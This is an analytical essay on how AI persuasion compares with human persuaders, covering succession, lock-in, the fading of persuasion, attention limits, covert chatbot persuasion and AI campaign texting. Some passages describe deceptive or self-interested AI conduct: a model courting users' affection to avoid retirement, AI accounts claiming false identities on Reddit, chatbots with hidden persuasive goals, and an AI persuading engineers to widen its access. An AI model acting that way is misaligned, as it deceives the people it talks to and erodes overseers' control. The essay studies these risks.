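In arguing that copies could co-operate perfectly, Sotala assumed that they all had one goal built into them. An operator who uses somebody else's chatbot usually describes the goal in the instructions, and the developer may have trained the model to refuse parts of it. In Williamson's terms, copies reduce three handovers to one, so if each handover preserves 90% of the leader's intention, he gets 90% of what he wants instead of 73%. If the model grasped or accepted only 70% of his intention, he would do slightly worse than with the human chain. Lieutenants would also misunderstand him in different ways, whereas copies would tend to make the same mistakes, which makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

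Copies may not be better at keeping secrets, either. If an operator told a chatbot to hide its purpose, it could slip in any conversation. If the chance of a slip were one in a million per conversation, and slips were independent, 1.2 million conversations in the first week would give about a 70% chance of at least one. A single user who noticed might not convince anybody, which was Hagen's point about confessions. But because the copies are so alike, other people could check the story by asking their own copy the same question, which nobody could do with a disgruntled Nazi speaker's claims. The operator might have removed the instruction by then, though.

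## How long a persuader and a persuasion last

Lieutenants may garble a leader's message, but they can also carry it on after the leader dies. Rasputin had no organisation, so his influence ended when conspirators murdered him in December 1916. A mob killed Joseph Smith, the founder of the Mormon church, in 1844, but the church now has more than 17 million members.

Death limits some persuaders much more than others. Persuasion also often wears off, and people return to their earlier views. Living forever would do little for a persuader whose listeners forgot everything within a week and never came back to hear more.

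### When leaders die in office

Leaders often lose power when things are already going badly, so what happens after they leave doesn't tell us much about how far they mattered. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of those deaths doesn't depend on how the country is doing.

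They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations because changes in the country may have caused them. They also dropped deaths for which they lacked growth figures and a few that came too soon after another leader's death. For each of the remaining 57, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after.

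A good leader can follow a bad one or the other way round, so gains and losses could cancel out in a simple average. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. They calculated a ratio, J, which is the variance of these changes divided by the variance one would expect if leaders made no difference. If leaders didn't matter, J would be about 1. It came out at 1.31, and the size of the effect follows from

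**extra growth under a better leader = usual variation in growth × √((J − 1) / T)**

Here T is the five years on each side, and a "better" leader is one standard deviation better than average. The standard deviation of growth in these countries was 6 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a better leader is 6 × √(0.31 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a lot. The calculation assumes that a leader and successor are no more alike than two leaders picked at random. If they tend to be similar, the true effect is larger.

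The effect came from autocracies, where J was 1.62 and a better leader added about 2.1 points a year. In democracies, a leader's death made no detectable difference. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in those with them.

In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death. But across all 57 deaths the average change in growth was close to zero, and the slight rise after autocrats' deaths could easily have been chance. Autocrats' deaths changed growth, but not reliably for the better. Jones and Olken also looked for unusual changes in wars and civil wars and found none, though wars are so rare that 57 deaths might be too few to reveal an effect. *Leader Value Added*, a later study of the same question, points out that little can be inferred from their result about any particular leader, so the Chinese case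 may be a coincidence.

Growth is a poor measure of harm, and few of these leaders were great persuaders. But the difference parties made suggests that death limits leaders who have built an organisation less than it limits those who rule alone.

### Heirs, offices and rules

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, used "charisma" to mean the quality that makes followers treat a person as having exceptional powers. He argued that this authority belongs to the person, so when the person dies, the followers must find a way to pass it on or the movement will fall apart. They can search for a successor by signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama. The leader can name an heir, the inner circle can choose one, or the leader's child can inherit the position. Followers can also attach the charisma to an office, so that a priest's blessing counts whatever the priest's character.

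Weber thought the leader's staff would push for such rules partly because they wanted to keep their positions and incomes. But the rules also restrict the leader's successors. Unlike a prophet, who can announce a new commandment whenever he likes, a bishop mostly has to apply the old ones. Jones and Olken considered their results closest to Weber's view, because individuals mattered most where institutions were weak.

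A succession is another handover, so Williamson's formula for control loss applies to it too. If each new leader keeps 90% of the founder's aims, fewer than half remain after seven successions (0.9^7 ≈ 48%).

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession is a weak point of tyrannies, as he argues in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) and in extracts posted earlier in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan thinks such regimes soften because potential successors see how much better life is in freer countries and lose faith in the system. A regime could shield them from these influences, but it would then fall behind its rivals. He therefore worried most about technology that solves the problem of succession, and about a world government with no freer country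 outside it.

Caplan put the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5%, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation thinks the risk is much lower.

The history is short and doesn't all support Caplan. Lenin's death in 1924 made way for Stalin, who was far worse. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan partly answers this by arguing that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top and that prospects stay bleak until the whole founding generation has died. Stalin belonged to that generation. But the Kim family in North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without giving up much control. A reader of Caplan's blog doubted that this could work for long, since a ruler can train his son to be brutal but the son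 may have no talent for it.

Many harmful persuaders also lost their influence before they died. Military defeat ended Hitler's rule. Father Coughlin's church superiors made him give up politics in 1942, and he lived for another 37 years.

### Lectures after the lecturer's death

Books and recordings outlive the people who made them. Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher who joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, recorded many hours of lectures in fluent, informal English before an American drone strike killed him in September 2011. His admirers kept copying the lectures. In November 2017 the New York Times reported that YouTube was now removing his videos in large numbers. A search for his name had returned more than 70,000 videos earlier that autumn and now returned 18,600.

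Some people who carried out attacks after al-Awlaki's death had his material. According to the indictment of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the bombers of the Boston Marathon in April 2013, he had downloaded a tract with a foreword by al-Awlaki. This is weak evidence of influence, because someone already drawn to violence would look for such material.

A case from al-Awlaki's lifetime is more convincing. In May 2010 Roshonara Choudhry, a London student, stabbed the politician Stephen Timms, who survived. She told police she had listened to more than 100 hours of al-Awlaki's lectures. She had never been in touch with him, so the recordings would presumably have affected her the same way if he had been dead.

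After al-Awlaki died, his words still reached people, but he could no longer answer them, adapt his message or give orders. American prosecutors said he had personally helped prepare the man who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, which a recording could not have done. When al-Qaeda fell out with the Islamic State after his death, supporters of both went on quoting him, since he could no longer say which side he was on.

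If dialogue is the main thing lost when a persuader dies, software might restore some of it. A chatbot trained on all of a dead preacher's sermons could answer new questions in his style. His followers probably would not accept the answers as his, because charisma in Weber's sense exists only as long as people recognise it. But they might accept the answers as a useful guide to what he would have said.

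### Models that do not age

An AI persuader doesn't need a successor the way a human does. Its weights are a file, and an exact copy will work as well in fifty years as it does today if somebody still has the hardware to run it. A later version of 80,000 Hours' page on totalitarianism warns that because AI systems don't die, someone could use them to keep an oppressive regime unchanged for millennia.

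Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the detailed case for this in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the intellectual work of humans. They start from the fact that people can copy digital information exactly, check it for errors and keep spares in many places. That information could be a detailed description of a goal or a complete AI system that has the goal. If the AI systems running an institution began to drift from the goal, the institution could compare them with the stored originals and replace them. Such an institution might pursue the same goal for millions of years, provided no outsider was strong enough to overthrow it. In Williamson's terms, each succession would preserve almost 100% of the founder's intention.

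All this depends on designers being able to give a system exactly the goal they want. A persuader, unlike a guard or a tax collector, also has to keep up with changes in people's language, jokes and worries. A preacher preserved from 2026 might sound quaint by 2086. To keep persuading people, the system would have to learn from them, and what it learned might also change its aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's stored originals would help detect such a change, but the system would still have to adapt.

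So far, AI companies have shown little interest in keeping models for decades. GPT-4o, which became so flattering in April 2025, came out in May 2024. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Thousands of users protested, and within five days OpenAI had restored it for paying subscribers, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). On 13 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures, 21 months after its release.

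Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied nearly 1,500 posts on X from the first wave of protests over the loss of GPT-4o. Over a fifth explicitly called the model a companion, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. The posts came from people upset enough to write them, so they are weak evidence of how the average user felt.

Software developers could still pay to use some versions of GPT-4o in their own products. In October, OpenAI was about to switch off the oldest of these, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One campaigner had just proposed that the company publish the weights of models it no longer develops. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for GPT-4o, but its publisher, Digital Matters, is a small blog, so the date may be wrong.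 OpenAI is retiring newer models too. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of that model considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

A commercial model therefore stays in use for much less time than most preachers spend preaching. But its owner can reverse a withdrawal, whereas a leader's death is permanent. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within five days in August 2025. Users had protested for its return, as lieutenants might fight for a human leader's. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o encouraged them to, but a system that was trying to stay in use would have good reason to win its users' affection.

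Nobody can retire a model whose weights are public. Anyone who saved a copy of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, can still run it, though it may be less persuasive than the latest models.

Someone running a long campaign could also continue it on a newer model by giving that model the same instructions and the records of every listener. Few human successors have inherited such complete notes. But the protests suggest that listeners notice the change. One user quoted by Clubic, who talked to a companion called Rui, said that Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. For people that attached, replacing the model may end the relationship even if the new one has read all their conversations.

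### What remained after ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone they had tried to persuade to answer the same questions again. In the three experiments on British policy, 2,782 people did so, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations, with a median of 10 months.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
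|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | -1.1 to 1.9 |

AI was still 1.5 points ahead, but only 14% of its effect and 5% of the humans' effect remained. This isn't enough evidence that AI's effects last longer, because the true share for humans could be anything from zero to about a quarter.

The researchers had thought AI's effects might fade faster than a human's. AI's long, quick messages give people less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. They found no sign of faster fading. They hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and the people who came back may differ from those who didn't. But people who had talked to AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for the missing participants.

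The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

A half-life makes the speed of the decline easier to picture. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the effect fades exponentially, so that it loses the same fraction every month. If it starts at E₀ and has fallen to E after t months, then

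**half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(E₀ / E)**

For AI, the estimated half-life is 10 × 0.693 / ln(12.9 / 1.9), or about 3.6 months. Given the confidence interval at follow-up, it could be anywhere from 2.0 to 5.1 months. Some participants answered after only five months, which would make the true half-life shorter.

Real changes of opinion probably don't fade at such a steady rate. In the same team's earlier experiments with nearly 77,000 people, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, whereas a half-life of 3.6 months would have left more than 80%. The experiments differed in other ways, but together they suggest that much of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades more slowly.

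Other studies report more durable effects because they followed participants for less time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), "lasting" means 14 to 16 days, and only 47 people completed the follow-up. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) had 400 participants and tested whether talking to an AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was practically the same after 14 days as at the start, but the margin of error was wide enough that almost half of it could have been lost. A habit of mind may also last longer than an opinion about one policy.

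Persuasion doesn't have to last to do harm. A voter needs to be convinced only on polling day, and someone who sees through a fraud a month later has still lost the money. The fading of persuasion protects people more from harms that require them to keep believing for years, such as staying in an abusive sect or supporting a long war.

### Talking to the same people again

To keep people believing for years, a persuader usually has to keep talking to them. Churches hold services every week, and parties hold meetings between elections. The offices and rules that Weber described provide both a successor and regular repetition. A parish gets a new priest when the old one dies, and its congregation hears a sermon every Sunday.

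A small model shows how much returning might help. Suppose that each 14-minute conversation lifts a listener back to 12.9 points above where they started, and never higher, and that the effect then fades with a half-life of 3.6 months. A human who holds 34 conversations a day on 250 days a year has 8,500 a year to share out. (This is generous to the human, since the 12.9 points are AI's average.)

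| Conversations with each listener | Average effect over five years (points) | Listeners one human could manage |
|---|---|---|
| One in five years | 1.1 | 42,500 |
| One a year | 5.0 | 8,500 |
| One every three months | 9.8 | 2,100 |
| One a month | 11.7 | 700 |

Because changed opinions fade, a human persuader's successes don't all accumulate over a career, and the persuader has to choose between a slight effect on many people and a strong effect on a few. In this model, moving on to new listeners produces the larger total effect. But a persuader who wants committed followers has to return to the same people, and returning every month means giving up more than 98% of the possible audience.

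An operator with enough copies of an AI doesn't face that choice, because the copies could talk to all 42,500 people every month. If the conversations were spread evenly around the clock, only about 14 would be under way at any moment. Being tireless helps an AI much more in keeping up these monthly conversations than in any single one.

In the model, the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has shown. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. Repeated conversations might add up to more than 12.9 points, as people come to trust a familiar partner. They might also become less effective, because an AI that persuades mainly by supplying facts will eventually run out of new ones, and because friends and rival campaigns have time to reply between conversations.

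Getting people to come back could also be expensive. Chen and colleagues estimate that it costs $3.68 to recruit and talk to one unpaid volunteer. At that rate, a monthly conversation would cost about $44 per person a year, of which only 60 cents would pay for running the model. A campaign might save money by writing to people who had already taken part, but many would presumably ignore the invitation.

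That expense disappears when people return on their own. OpenAI justified withdrawing GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Clubic calculated that this was 800,000 of 800 million users. By comparison, one human could hold a daily 14-minute conversation with 34 people. But many of GPT-4o's admirers came back for company or help with their work, and might not have stayed for political arguments.

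## The audience's attention, which AI does not supply

Every conversation needs a listener as well as a speaker. However many copies of an AI an operator runs, people won't talk to them for longer than they want to:

**minutes of dialogue ≤ min(minutes persuaders can offer, minutes audiences will give)**

Suppose a canvasser has 40 hours a week to talk with residents about a local tax. If residents are willing to spend a total of 1,000 hours on the subject, the canvasser's time is the limit, and software could raise the total from 40 hours to 1,000. If they are willing to spend only 10, the canvasser already has nobody to talk to for most of the week, and even a million copies of the software would add no more conversation.

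In 1971 the American economist Herbert Simon wrote that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Chen and colleagues built a similar idea into their estimate of what it costs to persuade a voter. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they assumed a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. The contests between AI and champion debaters tested only acceptance, because the researchers had paid people to receive the message.

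How much AI changes therefore depends on what a persuader lacks. A cult leader with thousands of admirers who would all love an hour alone with him doesn't have time to meet them all, but AI copies of him could. Most political campaigns seem to lack people willing to listen. Campaigns & Elections' *Voter Outreach is Getting Harder. Can Political Pros Fix it?* (2025) reported that Democratic and progressive campaigns tried to reach more American voters than ever in 2024, with 1.9 billion attempts on one software platform alone, but that a smaller share of attempts succeeded, as fewer people answered the phone, replied to texts or opened the door.

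Cheap AI could make attention scarcer. Each campaign gains by sending more messages, but voters who receive too many start to ignore all of them. If every campaign can afford ten times as many conversations, audiences may give campaigns less time in total.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A persuader could avoid the shortage by using attention people already give to something else. Many millions of people open a chatbot every day to get help with a letter or a recipe, and whoever controls the chatbot could slip political arguments into its answers.

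Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

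The covert arguments shifted people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that corresponds to 1 percentage point and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the covert effect might really be zero. (Adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise.)

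Kalla accepts that chatbots can persuade. He also worked with Chen and colleagues on the experiments in which newer chatbots outperformed a campaign video.

The most obvious explanation for the weak result is that people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy. The average effect depends on how many people came across the argument as well as on how well it worked:

**average effect = share of people who met the argument × effect on those people**

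The covert argument's average effect was about 9% of the open conversation's (0.034 / 0.36). Perhaps only about 9% of people met the covert argument and it worked as well on them as the open conversation, or everyone met it and it was less than a tenth as effective, or the explanation is somewhere in between. If few people met it, an operator could reach more of them by steering conversations towards the subject, at least until users noticed. But repeating covert arguments might achieve little if they are weak in themselves.

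One might expect the effect to be somewhat weak because an argument hidden in an answer about something else has to be brief and mild, whereas the AI that beat the debaters sent long replies full of facts. The effect of the earliest arguments may also have partly faded by the end of the eight weeks.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for policies people rarely discuss, but it applies less to subjects they bring to a chatbot themselves, such as debts, illnesses or a failing marriage.

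How much AI persuades people can depend on the subject. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* described an experiment with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro influenced financial decisions most and health decisions least. The researchers suspected that the model's safeguards made it cautious and repetitive about health. In one version, the model had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone, and it still shifted some people's beliefs. However, everyone who talked to the model had to complete at least five exchanges on the subject, so this experiment also guaranteed the participants' attention.

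Even a shift of one percentage point in opinion could matter if the chatbot were popular enough. Among a hundred million voters, that would be a million people giving a different answer about a policy, and some national elections have been decided by fewer votes. But an opinion about one policy seldom decides how someone votes, and the company would have to hide what it was doing from outside testers and most of its own staff.

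### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns that don't control a popular chatbot have to approach voters themselves. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI system that made almost 1,000 phone calls in five minutes, which would have taken one person days. The extra capacity didn't help. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* reports that nearly everyone hung up within seconds, when they heard a voice describe itself as an AI volunteer.

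For the 2026 midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that the chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds. Even candidates who dislike AI have adopted them. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who wanted to block unpopular data centres, said that using them was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

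KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) explained that a human usually writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts so far that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. He also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures can be true if the firm texts the same people several times or doesn't count a curt "no thanks" as a conversation.

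*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS News for a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. The hour may be an overestimate, because Santalucia gave KERA News the same range for people who exchange ten or more texts, which can take much less time.

Taking Tadepalli's figures at face value, here is what they would mean for a million voters:

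| Stage | Voters |
|---|---|
| Receive a text | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 17,000 |
| Stay for an hour or more | 1,700 to 3,400 |
| Change their answer about a policy, if the long conversations work as well as Kalla's open one | 360 to 710 |

If all 17,000 replies led to a conversation that effective, about 3,600 people would change their answer, or 0.36% of those targeted. This estimate is optimistic, since many replies are presumably requests to stop.

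AI's unlimited hours add surprisingly little here. If the long conversations took an hour each, between 43 and 85 people working 40 hours a week could have held them all. Software is cheaper and can answer at midnight in any language, but a shortage of volunteers was not the reason the campaign didn't talk to the other 983,000 people.

The brevity of text messages need not make them much less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI talks people out of conspiracy theories, found no detectable loss of effect when the AI was told to keep its answers short. The AI used about half as many words but made only a third fewer claims. A persuader may therefore be able to do more with a few minutes of attention than the longer experiments suggest.

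Chatbots also avoid the problem of human canvassers faking their work. During the 2024 campaign, some field organisers worried that canvassers were submitting fraudulent data, and some canvassers used software to make it look as if they were knocking on doors when they were somewhere else. This is the same kind of control loss that occurs with lieutenants. A chatbot's operator can at least read the transcripts. But the midterm figures come mostly from firms with a product to sell, and they measure the number of conversations, not whether anyone changed their mind.

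### Fake accounts that few people read

Covert influence operations, in which a government or company runs accounts made to look like those of ordinary people, also struggle to find readers. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli recounts that the first report covered five operations and graded them on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, meaning none drew much engagement from real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

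That report describes models much weaker than today's, and it covers only the operations that OpenAI caught, so it might leave out subtle ones. But the more readers an operation has, the more people might notice something odd and report it.

Fake accounts may still be a poor test of what AI does best. They mostly broadcast short messages to strangers and have no audience of their own. Fluent writing was expensive for a foreign propagandist before chatbots and is now nearly free, but a stranger's post still has to compete with everything else on the screen. Tadepalli points to hundreds of fake accounts, uncovered by a group called the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts they changed anybody's mind, although nobody seems to have measured it.

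### How good is AI outside the laboratory?

Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He therefore expects AI persuasion to make less difference than some people claim, whether it is used for good or bad purposes.

Tadepalli is blunter, calling the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer for long conversations and trust the AI by default. Their willingness to take part may also mean that they don't hold their views very strongly. He says that success in such studies does not carry over to the real world.

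His argument about attention is convincing, but his evidence from election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, when effective Republican persuasion should have produced the opposite error. These ads were broadcasts, however, so the results are almost no evidence about conversation. And if texting changes the minds of a few hundred or a few thousand people in a million, the effect would be undetectable given a four-point polling error.

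In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reached a more moderate view. Linch ranks persuaders in four tiers: the median human, the median professional, the best humans, and systems clearly better than any human. Current AI is placed between the first two. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would suggest a higher place, but Linch gives more weight to a general impression of how little AI persuasion has achieved in the world.

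The ranking and the experiments don't really contradict each other, because Linch's definition of persuasion includes attracting attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. Someone can win a typed argument with a stranger and still be a mediocre salesperson. Still, a low ranking based on real-world effects could reflect how little people have used AI for persuasion so far, rather than how persuasive it is. Convos, one of the texting firms, worked with ten campaigns in its first year and had signed up roughly fifty for 2026 by July.

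Linch also suspects that experiments miss part of what AI could do, since ethical rules forbid the most effective lies. The main example is a covert test by University of Zurich researchers on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The researchers' AI accounts, which ran on GPT-4o, were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI paid contractors to rate arguments that the same model had written for this kind of debate, it ranked above only about 78%.

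Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including a rape victim and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers abandoned the experiment after a public outcry, and Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used these comments to study how the AI invented identities and claimed authority.

Linch argues that the deception makes this test more realistic, because anyone using AI to do serious harm would lie too. That is a good point about tactics, but the gap between 78% and 98% doesn't show how much the lying helped, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments and the forum's users reported whether they had changed their minds. The test also avoided much of the problem of getting attention. The AI had to compete with other commenters, but it was answering people who had asked strangers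 to argue with them.

### People who come of their own accord

People may also seek out chatbots themselves. The Indian Express' *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend* described a survey by Elon University and The Washington Post in which 27% of American adults said they used chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions. Nearly a third of those regarded the chatbot they used most as a friend, which is about 8% of all adults, or roughly 20 million people. Among adults under 50, nearly 40% use chatbots in these ways, according to Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026).

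No canvasser has an audience like that. A campaign may struggle to get five minutes from a voter who spends an hour every evening telling a chatbot about her day. So how much time people give a persuader depends on what the persuader offers, and an AI that offers company can get far more of it than one that opens with a question about taxes.

El Destape's *El lado oscuro de la IA* reported that in Gressel and colleagues' romance-baiting experiment, volunteers who messaged both a human and an AI sent 80% of their messages to the AI. Only one of the 22 realised during the week that one partner was a machine. The AI may have received more replies because it wrote more often, but it still held more of the volunteers' attention than the human did.

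An AI that wins attention by being agreeable may lose it by arguing. Psychologist Anat Perry told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots always take the user's side and spare people the friction that human friends provide. Changing someone's mind usually requires some friction. A widow who talks to a chatbot for comfort might close it if it criticised her politics, and she could find a more soothing one within minutes.

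This makes a companion better suited to strengthening people's existing feelings than to reversing them. That would be a weakness in an election campaign, which aims to win over people who disagree, but much less of one for an extremist recruiter, who looks for people with a grievance and encourages it. Kalla's covert chatbot had the harder task because it always argued against the user's existing view.

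### When a few listeners are enough

A shortage of attention limits how many people a persuader can talk to, but some harms need very few. The 1,700 people who stay for an hour would disappoint a campaign that texted a million, but they would be plenty for a violent group seeking a dozen recruits, if they were the right people. Herley's Nigerian scammers also relied on targets selecting themselves. But people who will talk to a bot for an hour may just be bored, or may already support the candidate.

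Attention is probably least scarce inside AI companies. Engineers there read what their models write as part of the job, so a system trying to get one of them to widen its access, as Dassanayake and colleagues feared, would already have that engineer's attention. It would still have to convince someone who knows it is a machine and may have good reason to distrust it. We can't learn much about its chances from Kalla's experiment or the midterms, because the main difficulty in both was getting people to discuss the subject at all.

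It's also unclear how much we should learn from the lack of visible effects so far. Suppose we thought there was a 50% chance that AI could already persuade people on a large scale. If it could, we might think there was a 30% chance that somebody would have used it and left obvious evidence by now. Finding no such evidence should then lower our estimate from 50% to 41%:

**0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41**

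If we thought there was a 90% chance that obvious evidence would have appeared, the estimate would fall to 9%. Tadepalli's reasoning is closer to the 90% case, because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to these models and plenty of reason to use them. Few campaigns have tried AI conversations, which points towards the 30% case. The calculation applies to present systems. Later ones may be better at starting a conversation, an ability nobody has yet measured well.

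### Warnings and labels

Audiences can also learn to resist. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before a political conversation with an AI. They were warned that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans, who discussed housing with GPT-4.1 in one and one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other.

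The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect. The warning doesn't seem to have worked by reducing people's general trust in AI, which did not fall significantly.

The size of the reduction is less certain than that interval suggests. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and the warning reduced that by about 2.1 points, which would be a quarter rather than half. The methods weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 could be anything from 0.5 to 16.3. The percentages might also be too low, because the AI mostly argued against people's starting positions, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has talked to them. A warning can't prevent that part of the change.

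Participants also read the warning just before they talked to the AI. Someone who saw it once at school might have forgotten it by the time a friendly stranger texts them years later.

In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people outright that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Perhaps people don't mind that someone wants to persuade them as long as they trust the facts, and Orchinik and Rand's warning gave them a reason to doubt the facts. Orchinik and Rand also point out that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political opinions, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments.

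Labels that only identify the author as an AI don't seem to help either. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* described an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policy. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average, whether the arguments were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

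Diemer's voters, by contrast, hung up as soon as they heard that the caller was an AI. The difference may be that the readers in the experiment had already agreed to read. If so, a law requiring AI persuaders to identify themselves might protect people mainly by letting them refuse the conversation. It would do little for those who stay, or for people who have knowingly chosen an AI as a friend.

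### Accounts, computing power and rivals

Outside its own app, an AI needs an account for each person it pretends to be. Platforms can make each extra account more expensive by requiring a phone number or an identity document, and they can delete suspicious accounts. An operator might have enough hardware for a million conversations but only fifty accounts. However, criminals can buy or steal accounts, and these limits don't apply to a company that persuades people through its own chatbot.

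Developers can also train their models to refuse. According to El Destape, Anthropic told the researchers who ran the romance-baiting experiment that the version of Claude they used was no longer available, and that Claude Opus 5 responds appropriately in 97% of simulated scam conversations. The remaining 3% could still be enough for an operator who tries thousands of times, and such safeguards do not apply to models that anyone can download.

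A large government could afford the computing power for an AI to talk to every adult in the United States once a week, though few sects could. At Chen and colleagues' figure of 5 cents per conversation, this would cost about $13 million a week, or $690 million a year. The government would have much more trouble getting 265 million people to talk to the AI every week.

Rival persuaders have the same tools. If two candidates use equally good chatbots and a voter talks to both, much of the effect should cancel out. But a voter who talks only to the chatbot she likes will hear one side, much as German listeners did when one side controlled the radio. Some persuaders have no natural opponent. If a man is trying to get money from a widow he met online, nobody argues against him unless a bank clerk or one of her children notices in time.

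## Whether the historical record still applies

An AI that courts a widow for her savings is a romance fraudster, but it is also a chatbot, a computer program and an example of a new medium. How much harm we should expect from it depends on which of these groups we compare it with. Romance fraudsters try to rob everyone they court, whereas most people who use a chatbot come to no harm.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects every theory of probability that gives useful guidance, not just those that define probability as a frequency, where philosophers have often placed the flaw. His remedy was to treat all probabilities as conditional. For example, a man has no single chance of living to 80, but he has one chance given that he smokes and another given that he smokes and runs marathons.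 Hájek thought this removed the puzzle of which figure is true, but he conceded that people would still have to decide which one to act on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that choosing the right reference class is less of a problem for anyone who makes many predictions. An insurer with a million policies can see which of its classes gave bad predictions and change them. But the paper accepts that statistics can't settle an individual case. An AI company could use such methods to predict how many of next week's conversations will change somebody's mind. Whether AI will ever produce a persuader more harmful than the worst humans is closer to an individual case, since we don't have many similar predictions to check it against.

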